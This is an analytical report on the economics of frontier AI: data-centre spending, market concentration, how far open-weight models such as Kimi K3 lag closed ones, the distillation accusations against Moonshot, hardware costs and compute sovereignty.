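The suppliers are spending still more. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four largest data-centre owners' capital spending (on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion.

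This spending covers much more than a frontier model. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and most of the servers will handle customers' AI queries or run ordinary cloud software. But a company with that many servers can reserve some for a very large training run without asking an investor for permission, then run millions of copies of the resulting model.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI's Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to join the four at this level. It intends to spend $278 billion on the data centres in 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That is about forty times the value of the hardware in Colossus in March 2025, although the 2027 figure presumably covers buildings and power as well as chips.

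### Could governments pay?

In recent years the US federal government has spent roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development. The four companies plan to spend more than three times that on capital projects in 2026. Government computers are small by comparison. El Capitan, which the United States built for nuclear weapons research and switched on in 2024, cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what the hardware in Colossus cost.

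Pilz and colleagues trace how this gap opened, using data on about 500 AI supercomputers that operated between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. In 2019 the leader was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six years later, Colossus had more than fifty times Summit's performance.

Over the same period, the companies' share of total performance in the dataset rose from about 40% to 80%, and the public sector's share fell below 20%. Governments and universities kept building, and the performance of their leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and over six years that difference widens the ratio between the two about eightfold.

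The researchers estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though they think the overall distribution is about right. The owner of a machine is also not always its user, because a ministry or university can rent time on a company's machine. A government that rents gets computing power without the control that comes with owning the data centre.

The figures show what governments have chosen to buy, but the richest could afford more. The United States government spends about $7 trillion a year and could finance several frontier developers if Congress wanted to. A country such as Portugal or Denmark could not do so alone. At the central rate, one training run in 2030 would cost more than many European countries spend on defence in a year, and the country would still have to pay for the cluster, staff and experiments. Several states could share the cost,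 as they do for particle accelerators, but they would have to agree on who controlled the model.

### Why high fixed costs favour a few producers

Training costs the same whether a model ends up with a thousand users or a billion, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer must spend F each year to keep its model at the frontier, has n customers and pays c to serve each of them. Its average cost per customer is

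F/n + c

Suppose training costs $6 billion (F) and serving each customer costs $20 (c). A single company with 300 million customers would have an average cost of $40 per customer. If two companies split the market equally, each would pay for its own training and the average would rise to $60. A newcomer with 30 million customers would need $220 from each to break even.

An industry is a natural monopoly when one producer can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Their later article, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describes fierce current competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market in future.

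Stanley compares a language model to a railway, which is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Anthropic's finances have only recently fit this comparison. In the first half of 2026, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. If models do more computing for each answer, as Stanley expects, the cost of serving customers will matter more and having many customers will be less of an advantage.

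Data from users could instead favour concentration. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical study, models a developer that uses its customers' interactions to improve its product, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. In the model, above a threshold that depends on how much the data help and how quickly they go out of date, the leader's advantage grows and the market tends towards monopoly, even if the leader does nothing unfair. The mechanism is plausible, but establishing its strength in the real market would require empirical evidence.

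The number of developers that can survive at the frontier depends on the size of the market as well as on fixed costs. Suppose AI companies together earn $200 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support at most ten companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $100 billion and the market stays the same size, it can support at most two, but if the market also grows fivefold, it can still support ten. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of developers the market can support only if they grow faster than the revenue available to cover them.

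Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its compute and infrastructure costs, which were 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One successful company in an exceptional year is weak evidence about a whole industry, especially if some of its new customers came from competitors. But Anthropic's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training costs must soon exceed what anyone can earn from a model.

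The number of surviving companies matters most when it is small. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard economic model in which market power among m equal competitors is 1/m. Going from one company to four cuts it from 1 to 0.25, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it only from 0.10 to 0.04. The model concerns prices and profits, but something similar may hold for political power, because a second or third independent developer can expose the first one's abuses and a twentieth would add much less.

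### What could stop the rise in costs

The largest technology companies are now investing almost all the cash their operations bring in. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made $496.7 billion of capital investments and earned $498 billion in operating cash, according to the Turkish-language *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Unless their earnings grow too, they will have to fund any further increase from savings, loans or new shares. Bank of America expects the big data-centre owners to invest $1,163 billion in 2027 and to spend about $163 billion more than they take in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

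Investors have become less patient. Finance.ua reports that the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, although Google's slowing search business was part of the reason. Three weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record, and its shares rose 17% on the first day, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company that can show rapid growth can therefore still raise money.

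Such a company is at risk because it has to order computing power years before it knows how many customers it will have. Amodei said early in 2026 that if growth came a year late, or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A collapse in investment would slow the rise in costs, but it might also leave fewer developers. Amazon could rely on its retail business and Microsoft on its office software, while a company that sells only AI would still owe rent on its chips. A new developer might then be able to buy hardware cheaply, if it could find a lender.

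Electricity may be a firmer limit than money. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They think the chip industry could probably supply the chips and investors the money. The power may be harder to secure, because 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Companies could ease this problem by spreading one training run over several sites, which would favour those that already own many data centres.

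Chips and finished data centres are scarce in the meantime. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing than it can provide. Shortages slow everyone down, but they hurt newcomers most, because the established companies placed their orders years earlier and suppliers prefer large buyers with long contracts.

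Developers might also decide that bigger training runs are no longer worth the money. Lohn's figures for programming show that a tenfold increase may add little once a model already solves most of the problems. If skill and technique mattered more than size, a well-run team with a modest cluster could compete again. In 2023 Lohn thought this was the probable direction, but the spending since then suggests that the companies with the best information expect large clusters to keep paying off. They could be wrong, and some may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind.

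### Which form of the claim holds up?

The strong form of the claim does not fit the history well. Governments have lost ground as builders of AI computers, and Anthropic reached the frontier from nothing within five years. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, but if we count it as a giant firm for that reason, then a company can become a giant by succeeding at the frontier, and we can no longer use the claim to predict who will be shut out.

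The evidence better supports the weak form of the claim. The hardware cost about $800 million for GPT-4's cluster and $7 billion for Colossus, and companies now sign contracts for tens of billions. Universities, most start-ups and most governments acting alone cannot afford this. These figures do not prove that the number of frontier developers has already fallen. If revenue keeps pace with costs, several could survive for a long time. The survivors are likely to be companies that own huge data centres or depend on someone who does.

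Even the weak form applies only to building the newest models, since the cost of matching an older one has fallen quickly.

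## How soon do frontier capabilities reach those who cannot pay for them?

Anyone who cannot afford to train a frontier model can get its capabilities later, either by waiting years until a similar model costs much less to train or by waiting for someone else to publish the weights of one. The wait for open weights has recently been months, but only because a few developers give away models that were expensive to make.

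### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) uses "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. This efficiency rises when chips do more computing for the same money and when better algorithms reach the same result with less computing.

Higher efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given capability, so more developers can reach it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. Higher efficiency also increases what a fixed budget can achieve, which they call the performance effect, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

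Both effects can hold at once because the same improvement helps everybody. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on each model and a group of universities spends $10 million. If efficiency doubles, each gets what twice the money would have bought before. The universities are now closer to the company's previous model, but the company has trained a better one and still has a hundred times as much to spend. If both budgets stay the same, the universities follow the company's path after a fixed delay and never catch up. The delay in years is

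t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(a × h)

where C₀ is the original cost of the capability, C₁ is what the follower can pay, a is the yearly improvement in algorithms and h is the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. The value for money of chips used in machine learning has doubled about every two years, which makes h about 1.4. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, and a capability that cost $1 billion to train costs $10 million after about 3.2 years.

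Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls differ widely. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite research on image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell by 97.7% in seven years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. A later study, which ran to 2022, found that requirements halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. For language models, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports a claim by the Beijing company Moonshot AI that its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, scales about 2.5 times more efficiently than its K2 model from a year earlier.

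| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Basis | Time for the cost to fall from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 5.3 years |
| 2.5 times | Image classifiers to 2022; Moonshot's claim for K3 | 3.7 years |
| 3 times | Assumption | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | Assumption | 2.2 years |

Results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models, and Moonshot has an interest in reporting a favourable number. But even at the fastest rate in the table, the universities are more than two years behind.

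The real delay could be longer, because the formula assumes that the company's budget stays the same and that it shares every improvement. Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge that large developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some advances secret. If the company's spending grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found for frontier training runs, while the universities' budget stays at $10 million, the delay grows by about seven months every year, from 3.2 years for a capability that the company reaches today to 3.8 years for one that it reaches next year.

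How much the delay matters depends on the task. When greater efficiency first makes a new ability possible, only the largest spenders may have it for a while. Other tasks leave little room for improvement. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better digit reader. In a contest such as high-speed trading or a lawsuit, a slight advantage can win every time. A struggle for power is also a contest, though an investigator can expose an abuse without having the better model.

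### How far behind are open-weight models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It is far shorter than the delays in the table, though its length depends on the test used to measure capability.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than it. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If Epoch had required the open model's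 central score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used task length instead. METR, a research organisation, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months, though Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

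*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

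Other estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind OpenAI's models vary with the measure used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

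Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private ones, perhaps because their developers tune more aggressively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by a factor of almost two, which would turn Epoch's estimate of four months into nearly eight. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

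Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. Mozilla found the largest difference between Anthropic's Fable 5 and the best open-weight model in professional tasks graded by experts. Fable led by 92 Elo points, which means graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. No public test covers models that developers keep for internal use. If a company has a much better system than the one it sells, the lag behind the frontier is longer than outsiders can measure.

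### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published the full weights on 27 July, with a technical report and three pieces of its training software. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, so running it takes far more hardware than most organisations own.

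Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). In a broader ranking of text answers, it came ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. It scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, so by that measure it was less than three months behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

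Government tests were less favourable to Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole network attack, which only a few closed models had done before. The results are preliminary, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

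Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He noted that Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, which usually meant that K3 generated far more text per answer than its rivals. He also thought K3 was further behind in the first and largest stage of training than in the later ones.

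K3 gave anyone with enough hardware a model that could do serious work, though it did not erase the lead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) contrast it with DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025 but which, they claim, nobody used for economically valuable work. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. That is enough for many customers to credibly threaten to leave a closed supplier.

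### Why the lag is so short

Falling costs alone cannot explain a four-month lag. When costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a $1 billion training run still costs about $620 million four months later.

Much of the explanation is that the companies that release strong open-weight models have large clusters and expert staff, and begin training soon after the leaders do. The open-weight lag therefore measures how far well-funded developers trail the richest ones. A university that downloads K3 skips the years of waiting because Moonshot has already paid for the training.

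These developers also seem to get more from their compute than average progress in algorithms would allow. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is eleven times as high, yet the two models have similar scores. Algorithms improving sixfold a year would have cut the compute required only 2.3-fold between the two releases. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and K2.5's score may overstate its ability, but a difference this large suggests that something besides average progress in algorithms helped Moonshot.

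Published research is one source of help for followers, who can read which methods worked and avoid paying for the experiments that failed. Open developers also learn from one another this way. Moonshot, for example, released its report and training software for others to use.

Another source is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, but no longer has to discover by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

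### The accusations against Moonshot

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It said they had created more than 24,000 fake accounts and exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude, 3.4 million of them for Moonshot, according to a Russian-language article in The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

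The US government repeated the charge six days after K3's launch. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports. He described an internal platform that switched between several access routes to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objects to covert copying on a large scale.

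Others doubted or denied the charge. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some credited K3's own technical innovations. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation outright and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

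The public evidence at the time was suggestive at best. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That could result from distillation, but also from training on the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. Fable 5 also came out only in June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks with it before launching K3. That is long enough to influence the last stages of training but hardly enough to shape the whole model.

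Anthropic later published more specific claims, which The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* summarises from a Bloomberg report. Anthropic said Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts, most of them linked to Singapore and Japan, to pass its own customers' questions to Claude and present the answers as Kimi's. In one case it counted nearly 300,000 such requests. It concluded that Moonshot had then trained Kimi on the answers, and accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar practices. These details are precise enough for an outside investigator to check, but they come from a competitor that would gain from restrictions on Moonshot.

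Even if every accusation is true, nobody has shown how much longer the lag would be without distillation. Anthropic's Amodei wrote in July that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their supply of chips would normally allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but can't help them match or overtake it (Anthropic). This is plausible, because a copied answer is rarely better than the original. Distillation also makes the open-weight lag depend partly on closed companies selling their best models, because distillers would have nothing new to copy if those companies kept the models to themselves.

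### What is a four-month lag worth?

If the length of task that the leading models can complete doubles every D months, and open-weight models are L months behind on the same path, the leaders can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla puts the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so the 4.4-month lag it reports for open models corresponds to a factor of 1.74. If task length instead doubles every four months, a four-month lag is a factor of two. When the best closed model can manage a 16-hour task, the best open one can manage an eight-hour task. A year later, the figures are 128 and 64 hours. The lag is still four months, but the difference has grown from one working day to eight. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that "the months are denser now".

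For many users this lag hardly matters. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes needs a fixed level of ability, and once an open-weight model has it, the clinic loses nothing when closed models improve further. The lag matters more when people use AI against each other. A regulator whose model can follow an eight-hour chain of transactions may miss a fraud that a bank planned with a model that can follow a sixteen-hour chain.

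Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile, because followers can often close most of a gap quickly by copying, then slow down as they run out of things to copy.

A short lag could become decisive if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose a company builds a system that triples the speed of its research, and keeps the system private. Its competitors use older models that make them only one and a half times faster. They begin four months behind, measured at the pace of research before either had AI help. Over the next year the company makes 36 months of progress and the competitors make 18, so the gap grows to 22 months. By then the company might have an enormous advantage in hacking, weapons design or persuasion,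 while a comparison of the models on sale still showed a modest lag.

The example assumes that research can speed up threefold without hitting other limits. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and the company could not buy three times as many chips just because its software had improved. Competitors might also learn its methods from departing employees or stolen files. But if the speed-up is large and the company keeps its system private, wide access to models a few months old would do little to restrain it.

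### Falling prices and rising bills

People who cannot run an open-weight model can usually pay somebody else to run it, and the price of a given level of capability has fallen steeply. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or about threefold a year. In September 2026, it found that K3 cost 30% as much as Fable 5 and scored two points lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

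In AISI's cyber tests, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave $12.50 and $0.28. These are advertised prices, which may not cover a supplier's costs. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for generated text between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in the list price of an open model. Even if the whole bill rose 4.6-fold, the $0.28 task would cost only about $1.30.

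The price of new capabilities is another matter. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, so

cost of a task = price per token × number of tokens

A model that reasons at length, uses other software and checks its own work may need many times more tokens than one that answers immediately. If the price per token falls threefold but the hardest tasks take ten times as many tokens, those tasks cost more than three times as much. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, limited to 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or the newer and better Opus 4.6. A security company can easily pay for a thousand such attempts, but a student or a small charity probably cannot, even with the same access to the model.

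### Will companies keep publishing weights?

A small number of companies, most of them in China, make most of the strong open-weight models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's traffic, but a single order from the Chinese government could cut off most of the supply of the leading open-weight models used there.

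Companies also stop publishing weights for their own reasons. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's records. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but keeps Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers. Other companies publish weights with conditions attached. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires businesses with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently.

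A company that is behind has good reasons to publish its model. Publishing attracts developers who would otherwise use the leader's product, and it lets other firms serve customers the company lacks the chips to serve. Moonshot had to suspend new registrations within days of K3's launch because demand exceeded its computing power. The case for publishing weakens as the company catches up, because it gives up more revenue by releasing a model that people would pay a high price for.

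Some powerful companies support open weights. In July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter defending open-weight AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports. Google and OpenAI joined after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei said he had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it can sell chips to anyone who runs such a model. The signatories asked the government not to restrict open weights, but the letter does not commit any of them to publishing its best model. Mozilla notes that one major American laboratory returned to open weights that summer.

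If every developer stopped publishing model weights tomorrow, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would quickly fall behind. After a year, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months. With task length doubling every four months, the leading models could then handle tasks sixteen times longer than the best open-weight model could, instead of twice as long. A new group could train and publish a replacement, but with $10 million it would have to wait two to five years to match a model that costs $1 billion to train today.

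## Can people without a large data centre run or train advanced models?

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download, but running the model still requires hardware that can hold all 2.8 trillion of them. Training a comparable model takes far more hardware, which a few small developers hope to assemble by linking many people's machines over the internet.

### How much hardware does a model need?

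A chip works quickly only with weights in its own memory, so anyone who runs a large model normally has to fit all of it into the combined memory of several chips. The amount needed is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Moonshot's model card for K3 lists 4 bits per weight, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold the weights alone. At 16 bits per weight, which is often used for training, the user would need 70.

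In practice 18 chips are too few, because the published K3 file takes up 1.56 terabytes and would need 20. SemiAnalysis lists several parts of the model that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits, which helps explain the file's size. The chips also need spare memory for the text of each conversation, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, according to SemiAnalysis, presumably so that many people can use the model at a reasonable speed.

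K3's design saves calculation but not memory. Most of its weights belong to 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts, for each token. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion weights, 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory.

Newer chips hold more of a model, so a buyer needs fewer of them. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips, at a total cost of 100–200 million yen, very roughly $1 million. Raymond considers this unrealistic for an individual but possible for a company or research institute. The headline of a Chinese article, Zhang (2026), *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum at 2 million, presumably yuan, which would be about $300,000.

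Small models can run on a single graphics card made for computer games. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090. Epoch AI found that one such card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model that the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% on the same test seven months earlier.

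Epoch AI's data end in August 2025. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be longer. The four-month open-weight lag applies to the best open-weight models of any size, including models such as K3, which is 87 times as large as EXAONE 4.0 and would need a server room to run.

### Renting instead of buying

Most people who use K3 will pay someone else to run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Zhang reports that Fireworks, Together AI and other outside hosting companies supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, so if one host turns a customer away, they can go to another.

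Buying hardware makes sense only for heavy users. Suppose a $1 million system loses 28% of its value, or $280,000, in the first year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assume for AI hardware. That money would buy about 19 billion output tokens from Moonshot, or 51 million a day for a year. An organisation that needs fewer would save money by paying per token, even before counting electricity and staff.

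A third possibility is to rent the chips themselves and load the weights onto them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $420,000 for a year of continuous use, or about $100,000 for eight hours each working day. The hospital laboratory from the ladder of access could keep one version of the model this way and move it to another cloud company. It would still have to send patients' records outside the building, and the cloud company could still end the contract.

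### Why the number of copies matters

Weights are of limited use without compute, as Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?* argues and Moonshot itself found after launching K3.

A toy model shows how much this might matter. Suppose a group's influence equals the quality of its AI model multiplied by the compute it has for running it. An incumbent has a model of quality 2 and 80% of the compute, and its rivals together have a model of quality 1 and the other 20%. The incumbent's share of total influence is

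(2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 1 × 20) = 89%

If the rivals obtain the incumbent's model, the incumbent's share falls only to 80%, which is its share of the compute. The table shows the effect of transferring compute as well.

| Incumbent's share of compute | Its influence if rivals have the worse model | Its influence if rivals have the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |

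In this example, raising the rivals' share of compute from 20% to 40% limits the incumbent more than giving the rivals a model twice as good.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that influence grows in proportion to both quality and compute, so that two copies of a weak model equal one copy of a model twice as good. The assumption fails when a task requires a minimum level of ability. For example, thousands more copies of K3 might still not have passed the Chrome test that K3 failed in the government assessment. For a defender who needs that ability, a better model could be worth far more than the table shows.

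Extra copies can also run out of useful work. Once an auditor has searched a company's accounts thoroughly with twenty copies, twenty thousand more add little. If influence grew with the square root of compute instead, the incumbent's share would start at 80% and fall to 67% when its rivals got the same model. The toy model also treats the rivals as one group with one plan. It leaves out money, data and legal authority, although a judge with no compute can still order a company to stop, as long as the police enforce the order.

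### Who owns the computing power?

A country may have AI data centres on its territory without controlling them. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, therefore examines how much AI computing power a country hosts, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. It covers nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

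ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI. Most countries had no AI chips in these companies' clouds, though some may have them in private, university or government machines that the study did not cover.

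A researcher in a country without such a data centre can usually rent access to one abroad, so the map does not show who can use AI. It is a better guide to who can make rules for it. An earlier study by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins suggested that a state with AI computing power on its territory is better placed to impose its rules on AI systems than a state without any.

Foreign ownership weakens that advantage. If an American company runs a data centre in Warsaw, Polish officials can inspect the building, but an American court or agency may be able to give orders to its owner. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* gives an initial estimate, based on public data, that US companies operate 48% of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. Investment is only a rough guide to computing power, because it also pays for land, buildings and electricity.

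State-funded clusters can make a country less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but it would still depend on a few companies for chips. Nvidia, an American company, has most of the market for AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country could control every layer of AI. It recommends treating AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's freedom to decide, and warns that the slogan can also be used to justify protectionism or wasteful public investment.

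### Chip export controls

The United States uses its position in this supply chain to decide who may have the best chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology, and it has revised the rules several times.

These controls hinder wide access because they protect the lead of American developers, most of whom keep their best models closed, and hold back Chinese developers, who publish most of the strong open-weight models. If the controls worked perfectly, open-weight models would probably lag further behind the best closed ones. A government might accept that to keep a rival state from building military AI, but some of the harm would fall on people elsewhere who rely on open weights.

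It is hard to tell how well chip export controls work. Moonshot's shortage of chips after K3's launch is consistent with the controls being effective, but Anthropic was short of computing power too. If Moonshot trained K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, as American officials allege, the controls failed in an important case. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the allegation when Digital Trends reported it in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

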